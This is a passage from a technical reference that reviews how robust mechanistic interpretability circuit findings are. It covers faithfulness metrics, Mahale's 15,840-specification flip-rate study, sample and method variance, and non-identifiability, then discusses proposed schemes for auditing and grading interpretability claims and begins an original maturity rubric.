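ZF often needs several models to replace one test. To predict fatigue, for example, one model computes the stress in a part, and a second uses that stress to compute how long the part will last. Suppose the life falls with the fifth power of the stress, and the true stress is 10% higher than computed. The part then lasts 1/1.1⁵, or 62%, of the predicted time, even if the fatigue model is perfect. The stress model's developers may have accepted a 10% error when they validated the model for another purpose.

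Such errors are one reason Barbedienne and colleagues argued in June 2026 that credible submodels do not guarantee a credible simulation architecture, their term for a set of linked models. Another is that coupling can produce behaviour that tests of the separate models can't reveal. Each submodel is also valid only over a certain range of inputs, and in the architecture another model supplies those inputs and may go outside that range. The definition of credibility in V&V 40 leads to the same conclusion, because a team establishes a model's credibility for one context of use, and connecting the model to others creates a new context.

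The experimental data needed to validate the whole architecture often don't exist early in a design, and carmakers and suppliers may be unable to share the data they have. Suppliers can also protect their know-how by delivering compiled models, which the carmaker can run without seeing how they work.

Without such data, a team can still measure how much each submodel influences the final output, as Barbedienne and colleagues suggest. The Morris method, an established technique, changes one parameter at a time from several random starting points. With 30 parameters and 10 starting points, it takes 10 × (30 + 1) = 310 runs, which is feasible for a quick model but not for a fire simulation that runs for weeks. Barbedienne and colleagues also consider Granger causality, a statistical test from economics that checks whether past values of one signal help predict another. It could work on the signals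 passing between models, without varying the models' parameters.

The results hold only for the scenarios tested. A model of brake temperature may barely affect the output in city traffic but dominate it on a mountain descent. Influence also doesn't imply error, since a submodel can strongly affect the output and still be accurate. A carmaker could use such an analysis to decide which supplier to press for better evidence, but it would still need to measure the assembled system to find out whether the combined prediction is right.

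## How much interpretability results change with the analyst's choices

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the test as well as on the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got very different scores.

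The score rose when Miller and colleagues ablated single connections between components (edges) instead of whole attention heads. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit usually favored the right name by a wider margin than the full network did. The score fell when they ignored the word positions that the circuit specified. It also varied widely from sentence to sentence under the same method.

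Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the scores. Suppose the full network scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 units on one sentence and by 1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1.5. The circuit's average margin is 2.25, or 90% of the network's 2.5. But the percentages for the two sentences are 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, while Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

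Often no single test is correct, because each one measures something slightly different. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network, built from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing this edge's activity with activity from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge is judged not to be part of the circuit, but it is judged to be part of the circuit if its activity is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the position. An analyst has to decide whether working out the position is part of the task. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, each of which had used a different method.

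Analysts who make different choices can reach contradictory explanations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), and later *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), explained how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as combining two reorderings of a list into a single reordering with the same effect. Both explanations passed peer review and seemed credible, yet they contradicted each other, according to Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reconciled the two explanations, each of which was partly right. Differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare directly.

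### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often competent analysts would contradict each other if they studied the same network with the same software but different settings. Mahale again used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task, and published the analysis plan before the main run. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their general logic, and that documentation could include a circuit.

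An analytic specification is one complete set of an analyst's choices. Mahale varied seven of them, taking every option from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective that guides the search for a circuit | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Source of the altered sentences that some ablation methods use | 4 |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
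| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the sample of prompts | 5 |

Two of the ablation methods don't use altered sentences, so the second and third rows give 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 combinations. Multiplying by the other options gives 18,480 specifications. One search objective crashed on every run, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so the remaining 7,561 produced a usable claim.

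A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard statement about where the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of specifications, n is the number that give a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements.

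Suppose ten analysts study the same network, and five attribute a behaviour to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analysts. Both analysts say "early" in 5 × 4 = 20 of these pairs, "late" in 3 × 2 = 6 and "middle" in 2 × 1 = 2, so they agree in 28 pairs and disagree in 62. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which they disagree, which is 62/90, or 69%.

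In Mahale's study, the flip rate was 73.2%, compared with about 89% if nine statements had been equally common. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the usable specifications. The next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. Across circuits of all sizes, 47.9% of the claims were for early layers and 43.6% were for late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges.

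Part of this conflict comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A third of the usable circuits had 10 edges, and over a quarter had 10,000, almost a third of the network's total. A short list of the most important edges and a broad map of everything involved could both be accurate and still point to different layers. A reader who saw only the words "late layers" would not know which one the analyst had produced.

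### Standardising the choices

Mahale tested whether one choice caused most of the disagreement by comparing only specifications that shared the same choice. If one did, a regulator could prescribe it.

| What the compared specifications have in common | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Source of altered sentences | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
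| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Nothing, but the statement leaves out circuit size | 57.3% |
| Circuit size, and the statement leaves it out | 27.1% |

Of the seven choices, the metric matters most, but analysts would still disagree more often than not if it were prescribed. Circuit size matters more than any of the seven, although it results from the analysis and Mahale did not set it directly. With size removed from the statement and held fixed, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance.

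That 27.1% averages over circuit sizes with very different rates of disagreement. All circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, so no same-sized pairs disagreed. Among circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer, Mahale's figures imply that about 45% of same-sized pairs disagreed when the statement included the size class. An analyst who wants an explanation short enough to understand would use those smaller circuits.

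The circuits found by the search still carried information. Mahale compared them with random sets of edges. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of the pairs found by the search disagreed, compared with 42.3% of the random pairs. The search's circuits were more consistent at every size up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits agreed more often, mostly because they had begun to touch every component in the network, and a circuit that does so always yields the same statement. This also made the random circuits look more consistent before size was matched, with a flip rate of 67.7%.

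The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it. The 73.2% figure weights every specification equally, whereas real analysts probably favour a few default settings. The threshold removed specifications unevenly, so one metric accounted for a quarter of the planned specifications but 52% of the usable ones.

Adding the defensible methods that the software leaves out would lower the flip rate if they mostly supported the most common statement. Their omission therefore doesn't make the result a lower bound for the whole field, as Mahale claims it does. The low accuracy of some circuits is a more serious problem. Average accuracy ranged from 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones, and guessing between the two names would achieve about 51%. Many reviewers would reject a circuit that inaccurate before asking whether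 another analyst agreed with it.

### A different sample of sentences

Two analysts may disagree because they used different example sentences, chose different methods, or studied a network that has more than one good explanation. Collecting more sentences helps only with disagreement caused by the choice of sentences.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much a circuit depends on the sample of examples used to find it. They tested three language models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. From each set of examples, they drew 100 new sets, with some examples repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit using each one. On average, two circuits shared 56% of their combined edges. For example, two circuits of 100 edges each would overlap this much if they shared 72 of their 128 distinct edges. Méloux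 and colleagues tentatively suggest 80% as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Some of this variation comes from the network. Exact calculations of each edge's effect, one sentence at a time, gave a standard deviation that was often close to half the mean, so an edge's importance could vary widely between sentences. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so most searches use a faster approximation based on gradients (how quickly the output changes as an activation changes). With the approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A larger sample would steady the average, and a better approximation would remove some of the added noise, but neither would make an edge equally important for every sentence.

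These results seem to conflict with Mahale's, where fixing the random seed lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. But the specifications in that study still differed in six other ways, which were enough to make most pairs disagree. Isolating the effect of the sample would require pairs that differ only in the seed. The two studies also measure different properties, a circuit's edges and the layers it occupies, and a circuit can lose many edges and still lie mostly in the early layers.

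### A different method or comparison

Changing the method can produce a different circuit with nearly the same score. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of a search on a Llama model that had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt. Six of the seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model in 19% or 20% of cases. But their overlap with a reference circuit, the most typical of the seven, ranged from 9% to 100%. An analyst who had run only one search would have seen an error of about 20% without learning that a nearly separate set of edges did equally well.

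Analysts can also disagree because they compare circuits differently after finding them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary version with one trained so that 75% of its weights were zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. The overlap between the two lists averaged 0.67, which is the score when two such lists share eight heads.

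Many heads had tied for a place in the top ten, and the program had broken the ties by choosing whichever head came first in its numbering. It used the same numbering for both networks, so it tended to pick the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the circuits and their scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

Other results held up better. Sheng and Fu looked for components that appeared in the circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for single-rule proofs. Removing these components from the 75%-sparse network cut accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the matching single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. This result supports a claim about what the components do, and it does not depend on how the program ranks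 tied heads. Sheng and Fu ask researchers who claim that two networks share a circuit to report the tie-breaking rule and the overlap expected by chance.

### When several explanations fit perfectly

Analysts who used the same sample and method would agree, but that would not show that their explanation was the only good one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for them to try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

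Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They could read each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in all. Readings can differ because the same function can be computed through different intermediate steps, as in "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like their steps, both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

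Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not single out one value. The explanation of this network is non-identifiable by the criteria Méloux and colleagues tested. They had tried every circuit, so a better search could not narrow the explanations to one. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

Nobody can repeat this exhaustive search on a language model. In the small networks, the median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But the number fell as networks learned more functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks and also learn far more tasks, so it is unclear from these results whether they would have more such explanations or fewer.

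Unstable results in a large model therefore don't prove that it has several valid explanations. In their study of variance, Méloux and colleagues point out that small samples and poor approximations can also make results unstable. Mahale's flip rate has the same limitation. It combines every source of disagreement, so it cannot be used to determine how much would remain with unlimited data and exact calculations.

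### Different circuits, same computation

Analysts who find different circuits may still have found the same mechanism. If several connections in a network do the same job, a search that removes unnecessary ones has to keep some and drop others, and a tiny difference in the data can change which ones it keeps. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* using a copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of different sizes.

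The circuits were less specialised by word frequency than they looked. In the largest model, two circuits found with equally common words shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and circuits found with words of different frequency shared 36.6%. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency raised accuracy on the other frequencies by 81% to 97% as much as they did on that one. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared under at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

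Bayat Makou and colleagues also bypassed the circuits and swapped internal activity between prompts. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activity at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts used equally common words made almost no difference.

Their tests could have missed a real difference, so they built a case where one existed. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. In all six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the copying-task result much more convincing, although a network built to contain two separate rules is an easier case than a language model whose rules overlap.

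The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated part of the study on a grammar task, edges again transferred well between word frequencies, but the gap between the two directions reversed in most models.

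They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides such differences. Many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one belongs to the circuit. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only those the search had chosen. A high score on this test can therefore come from connections outside the proposed circuit.

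Mahale replies that the circuits in the 15,840 analyses were not interchangeable. On average, two circuits agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong for 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits work differently.

That conclusion is too strong. Circuits that are right only half the time may disagree because they have failed to capture the task. Accurate circuits can have a low kappa even when they agree on most sentences. If two circuits are each right on 95% of sentences and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of sentences by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa is then zero, even though both give the right answer on about 90% of sentences. Mahale's most accurate circuits agreed on 92% of sentences, within the 78% to 93% that Bayat Makou and colleagues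 report for their four larger models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but used one main search method, with a fixed threshold for each model, while Mahale changed the methods and thresholds. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried a gradient-based search from the same family as Mahale's. Its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while circuits of the same size from their main method recovered 79% to 99%. So some of the disagreement Mahale found may come from searches that found poor circuits. Running the transfer tests on only Mahale's accurate circuits would help show how much.

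Even if several circuits carry out the same computation, the choice between them can matter. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls the behaviour well enough for its purpose. Any one of several equivalent circuits might then be enough to predict a model's answers on familiar inputs. But a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability by deleting a circuit needs to know about the alternatives, because they may take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

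## Proposals for auditing and grading interpretability claims

Someone who reads about one circuit usually can't tell how many other circuits would have fitted the network equally well, or which checks the researchers skipped. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed ways to rate such work. Like the Sandia table, their schemes give readers a few ratings instead of a long paper, but the ratings may apply to a study, a single sentence or a whole family of methods.

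### An audit that fails on the metric

Lan and colleagues propose a website for continuous public review, where researchers would post results that rarely become papers, such as failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments. Users would also debate guidelines, and professional auditors could adopt the ones that hold up. The site would record which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the site would mark the claims that depend on it as dubious and alert the people who follow those claims.

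They illustrate an audit with an invented medical study. A language model reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers have used activation patching to find the components responsible, so that developers can adjust only those when clinical guidelines change. The auditors identify the exact model, code and test set. They confirm that the altered descriptions used in the patching read naturally and lower the rate of correct labels, and they rerun part of the study with new seeds and prompts. These checks pass, but the study had measured only the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors measure the model's preference for "urgent" over "non-urgent", several of the components have a negligible or negative effect.

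For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 30%, "non-urgent" 30%, and other words 40%. After patching, "urgent" has 40%, "non-urgent" 50%, and other words 10%. The probability of "urgent" has risen, but "non-urgent" is now the more likely answer. The logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "urgent" divided by that of "non-urgent", has fallen from 0 to ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. In Lan and colleagues' example, the auditors reject the central claim and tell the researchers to repeat the study with metrics chosen in advance.

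The verdict is right if the model has to choose between the two labels. If the hospital's software instead raised an alarm whenever the probability of "urgent" passed 35%, the paper's metric would be the relevant one. An auditor has to know how the hospital will use the output before calling a metric wrong. A rule that fixed only the metric would still leave most of the disagreement that Mahale measured.

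### From a measurement to a letter

Lan and colleagues also sketch how software could turn evidence into a grade from A to E. Their example is the claim that a circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary connections. They use probabilistic soft logic, in which statements can be partly true, with truth values from 0 to 1. A language model first extracts the measurements from the paper. A second program applies weighted rules, such as "if removing a connection lowers performance, that connection is necessary", and looks for the truth values that violate the rules least. It then compares the value for "this circuit is minimal" with a series of thresholds that starts at 0.95 and 0.90 and ends at 0.60.

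They list the quantities but do not specify the rules. Suppose a circuit has ten connections and reproduces the behaviour well enough to count as sufficient. Removing any of the first nine destroys its performance, so each gets 0 for "removable". Removing the tenth reduces performance by only 20%, so it gets 0.8. The average is 0.08. If minimality is 1 minus the average, the circuit scores 0.92, which passes the second threshold but not the first. If the thresholds correspond to the grades in order, the circuit gets an A−.

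The recipe allows using the sum instead of the average. The sum is 0.8, so minimality drops to 0.2, below every threshold, and the same circuit gets an E. The average is flawed too, because a circuit with 100 connections, eight of them entirely useless, would also score 0.92.

Backup components are a problem under either version. A rule like the one above would treat the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small as almost entirely removable, because backup heads take over when those are removed. An A for minimality also would not show that the circuit works on new sentences. Lan and colleagues present the grades as a recipe and have not tried them on real papers.

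They did build and run a simpler tool, which gives a language model a written explanation of a circuit and a list of ten checks. The model is told to mark a check as failed if the evidence is missing or unclear. The checks include necessity, sufficiency, held-out data and comparison with null baselines. A toy explanation of the indirect object identification circuit passed eight. It failed the other two, which require repeating the search with several random seeds and exploring ties when the search removes connections one by one. The second failure matters because tie-breaking alone had produced most of the overlap that Sheng and Fu first found between two networks' lists of heads.

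One of the eight passes was for claiming that the circuit is minimal or sparse, but the claim alone is not evidence. The tool also reads only the text, so an author who wrote "we repeated the search with ten seeds" would probably pass the corresponding check, whatever the searches found. One toy example can't show how often the tool makes mistakes.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

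Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, object that researchers treat a good test score as proof of a cause. Suppose patching a head changes the network's answer. To conclude that the network normally uses this head for the task, the researcher must assume that the patch did not activate a parallel route that is usually dormant. A large effect can't confirm this, because activating a dormant route could also produce one. Economists call such a condition an identification assumption, because the data identify a cause only if it holds. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which patching the supposed direction of a feature changed the behaviour as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect.

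They coded ten well-known papers on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible codes | Number of papers with each code |
|---|---|---|
| A: causal claim in the abstract | Explicit with a stated basis; explicit without one; implicit; association only | 0; 2; 8; 0 |
| B: identification assumptions in the main text | Dedicated section; partial discussion; none | 0; 6; 4 |
| C: falsifiability | A test that could refute the claim; sensitivity analysis only; neither | 0; 3; 7 |
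| D: test score used in place of an assumption | Yes; partly; no | 5; 3; 2 |

Both papers that avoided the substitution in dimension D were critiques of existing methods. One person did the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

Some of the codes are hard to defend. Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect object identification got the lowest code for falsifiability, and Lin and Liu write that it never addressed the problem of parallel routes. But Wang and colleagues reported the backup heads and searched for cases where their circuit failed to match the full network. Their paper only lacks a section that lists the assumptions by name. The audit is therefore better at showing how openly a paper states its assumptions than at showing whether anyone tested them.

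In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders agreed on dimension B for 57% of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, and on dimension D for 77%, with a kappa of 0.43. Between 19 and 26 of the papers had used a test score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. In a further recoding, agreement on dimension B was barely above chance, at 0.08. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the rubric is unclear.

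Their firmest result is that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on identification assumptions. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract rarely shows which sections a paper has. The ten-paper audit is better evidence on this point because it included the main texts.

Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
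2. Name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

For the indirect object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route the network uses and that patching activates no other routes.

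### Claims that outrun the method

In another position paper, *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare the wording of a claim with the method behind it. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. For a model that refuses harmful requests, a claim on the first rung, association, is that certain activations predict refusal. A claim on the second, intervention, is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A claim on the third, counterfactual, is that on one particular prompt, where the model gave a harmful answer, a certain change to the activations would have made it refuse.

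The score for a claim is

gap = max(0, rung of the claim − rung of the method).

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations, and it can tell plural nouns from singular ones. This shows association, which is rung 1. If the researcher writes that the model "encodes" grammatical number, the pilot's codebook puts the claim on rung 3, so the gap is 2. Patching is on rung 2. If a researcher uses it to claim to have found "the circuit" for a task, the gap is 1, because "the" suggests that there is no other circuit, which puts the claim on rung 3.

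Joshi and colleagues applied this to 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read each paper, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs under human oversight. One claim had no method to rate. Of the other 185 claims, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two, so 53.5% went further than their method. Excluding gaps that came only from "the" or from conventional verbs lowers this to 47.0%. The average rate was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied work.

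To check the scores, Joshi and colleagues gave the same claims, papers and codebook to seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% with Mistral Large. It was 41.9% with Opus 4.5, which this time had a fixed prompt and no human guidance. "Between a third and two thirds" is therefore a safer summary than their "roughly half".

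The models agreed more on the method's rung than on the claim's rung. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the claim. Only the method score met the standard of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set for both in advance. All seven models agreed on the claim's rung in only about a third of cases. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. Joshi and colleagues warn that the models all learned from the same literature and may reproduce its habits, so even perfect agreement would not prove the ratings right.

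The exercise cost about $139 in model fees, which makes the approach attractive for screening thousands of papers, but the rules need fixing first. The codebook puts "encodes" on rung 3, while the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer authors puts "X encodes Y" on rung 1, association. An author who followed the checklist could write that a probe shows the model "encodes" number and still get a gap of 2 from an annotator using the codebook.

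A gap also doesn't mean the finding is wrong. One of the papers used to calibrate the annotators had gaps of up to two rungs, yet several groups had independently replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues recorded whether other researchers had replicated each result, but they do not report whether claims with gaps failed to replicate more often. That comparison would show whether the score is useful for anything beyond correcting how claims are worded.

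### Virtues of a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from the conflict between the two explanations of how small networks combine group elements, which more precise wording would not have settled. They ask what could justify preferring one explanation to another. They first require that an explanation be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace a causal chain and make testable predictions. They then compare the explanations that qualify on twelve virtues drawn from four schools in the philosophy of science.

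They give most of the virtues a formula. Accuracy is the probability the explanation gives to the data it was fitted to, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to later data. Co-explanation measures how much better it accounts for several observations together than one at a time. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit raises the value of

log(accuracy) − complexity.

Suppose an explanation has a complexity of 100 bits and a log accuracy of −20 bits, so its score is −20 − 100 = −120. It doesn't fit some sentences, so a researcher adds an exception, which adds 15 bits of complexity. If the fit improves by 5 bits, the score falls to −130 and the exception was not worth adding. If the fit improves by 18 bits, the score rises to −117, so the original explanation was too easy to improve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right measure of simplicity for neural networks is an open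 question, so two researchers could get different scores from this formula.

They judged whether four methods address each virtue well, moderately or poorly, without using the formulas. Clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups, does poorly on tracing causes and so fails one of the basic requirements. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, do well on falsifiability but only moderately well on being hard to vary, because researchers can keep adding features. Circuits do well on accuracy but poorly on unification, since most studies explain one task's circuit without relating it to others.

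Compact proofs are the strongest of these proposals. Researchers turn an explanation of a network into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input would give the exact accuracy but take a great deal of computation. A good explanation lets the program do less computation and still guarantee a high minimum. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

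These marks describe what a method's users tend to care about, and every circuit gets the same marks. They can't be used to settle a dispute between two explanations from similar methods, which was the problem Ayonrinde and Jaburi started with. Settling one would require calculating the virtues for each explanation.

### One circuit under four schemes

Suppose a paper uses patching to support the claim "this is the circuit for indirect object identification". The table shows what each scheme would report, using published ratings of this circuit or method where they exist.

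| Scheme | What it rates | Result | What would improve the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit checklist | Evidence described in the text | 8 of 10 checks passed | More seeds and a study of ties, or a sentence reporting them |
| Assumption audit | Disclosure | Implicit causal claim; partial discussion of assumptions; no falsifiability test; test score used in place of an assumption | A numbered section on assumptions, with tests |
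| Causal ladder | Strength of the wording relative to the method | Gap of 1 | Writing "a circuit" instead of "the circuit" |
| Explanatory virtues | Quality of explanations from this type of method | Good on accuracy, poor on unification | Nothing the paper's authors could do alone |

An author can improve the causal-ladder score by changing one word, without a new experiment. This is fair because the score concerns wording, but it means a paper with weak evidence can get a perfect score by claiming little. For example, a probe that detects plural nouns has a gap of 0 if its author claims only that it detects plural nouns, but the reader learns very little about the network beyond the fact that the author was careful.

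Barez and colleagues call Lan and colleagues' platform and the explanatory virtues "largely conceptual". They instead propose measuring whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, how stable it is, whether its components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use it. Sufficiency is calculated the same way as Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score, so Wang and colleagues' circuit scores 87%. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the components are removed, and the circuit's main name-copying heads score only 5%. Neither score depends on how a paper words its claims. Barez and colleagues admit that any pass mark may be arbitrary and that measuring everything could take too many resources for large studies.

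In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) also want interpretability claims to predict which inputs will cause trouble before anyone sees a failure. This demand matters more to a developer. In one case they cite, a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations failed to carry over to ordinary web text. None of the four schemes in the table records whether an explanation correctly predicted such a limit.

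The schemes also don't set a required level according to the decision at stake and the harm a mistake could do. A hospital that wants to modify a triage model and a student who is curious about grammar would get the same marks for the same circuit.

### False rigour and a young field

Critics of such schemes worry that a study will look sound because it passed a checklist. Lan and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "false sense of rigor", but reply that guidelines should be one consideration among many, and that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. This is sensible, but it fits badly with their letter grades, because few readers will treat an A as one consideration among many.

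Lin and Liu expect that some authors will fill an assumptions section with boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. They also supply templates for authors to copy, which makes boilerplate easier to produce. The low agreement between their coders suggests that reviewers would often disagree about which sections are perfunctory.

The other worry is that standards will freeze a field that is still working out its methods. Lan and colleagues answer that early drafts bring disagreements into the open, that guidelines should set only minimal requirements, and that general techniques such as patching and steering will last even if particular tools don't. They want the guidelines to be a "living document" to which anyone can propose changes. Frequent changes can also cause problems, as Sandia found when its analysts asked for a stable target.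 A pass in March may not mean the same as a pass in September, though dated versions would help. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist is not meant to discourage exploratory work or make publication harder.

The worry about freezing the field applies less to disclosure requirements than to minimum scores. A researcher with a completely new method can report how many seeds they tried and what would prove them wrong, but may have no way to meet a minimum score designed for circuits.

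False rigour is the more serious problem, and researchers could test for it. Lan and colleagues recommend InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial networks with known circuits, for checking whether a method finds the right mechanism. Researchers could use the same networks to test whether explanations that pass nine or ten checks are wrong less often than those that pass five. If they aren't, a higher score reflects how well the paper is written and is no evidence that its explanation is correct.

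## What a maturity rubric for interpretability claims would contain

The schemes proposed so far for interpretability leave out the decision a claim is meant to support. A rubric modelled on Sandia's table could include it. The rubric below is original to this reference, and no laboratory or regulator has adopted or tested it. It has seven rows with levels from 0 to 3, and a claim reaches a level only if it also meets the requirements of all lower levels.

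Scores are whole numbers, because a reader can't tell from a 1.7 which requirement a team missed. In most rows, a higher score means that researchers know more about an explanation's weaknesses, whatever their size. A study that uncovers a serious gap can therefore raise a score, just as Sandia's hypothetical team raised its score by finding out how much its welds varied. The assessor writes the size of each weakness next to the score.

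### Four things to settle first

Before scoring, the assessor needs to know the exact claim, the model version, the range of inputs and the decision the claim will inform. If any of these is missing, the assessor gives the claim no scores and tells the decision maker in writing which one is missing.

The claim, the model version and the inputs are easy to state for Wang and colleagues' circuit. The claim is that GPT-2 small finds the names in a sentence, discards the repeated one and outputs the other, using 26 attention heads. The version is the public GPT-2 small, which no longer changes. A developer may update a commercial model every few weeks, and the scores would then apply only to the version tested. The inputs are sentences generated from 15 templates.

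Wang and colleagues had no decision in mind, so this example uses an invented one. A hospital keeps a log of who holds the morphine. Software based on GPT-2 small completes entries such as "When Mary and John met at the end of the shift, John gave the morphine to", and a nurse checks each name. The hospital wants to stop these checks, and the developer argues that this is safe because the circuit shows how the model picks the recipient. GPT-2 small is too old to use for this job, but the task matches the published circuit, and a wrong name would matter.

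| Row and its question | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** what does the explanation leave out? | Not measured | Average score on the task; omitted parts listed | Shortfall measured separately for the model's right and wrong answers, and for each type of omitted part | The same over the whole input range, with the worst cases described |
| **Mechanism:** do the parts work as stated? | A list of parts without functions | Functions inferred from patterns of activity | Interventions or weights confirm the functions of the main parts | The same for all parts and their interactions; nothing tuned to the outputs |
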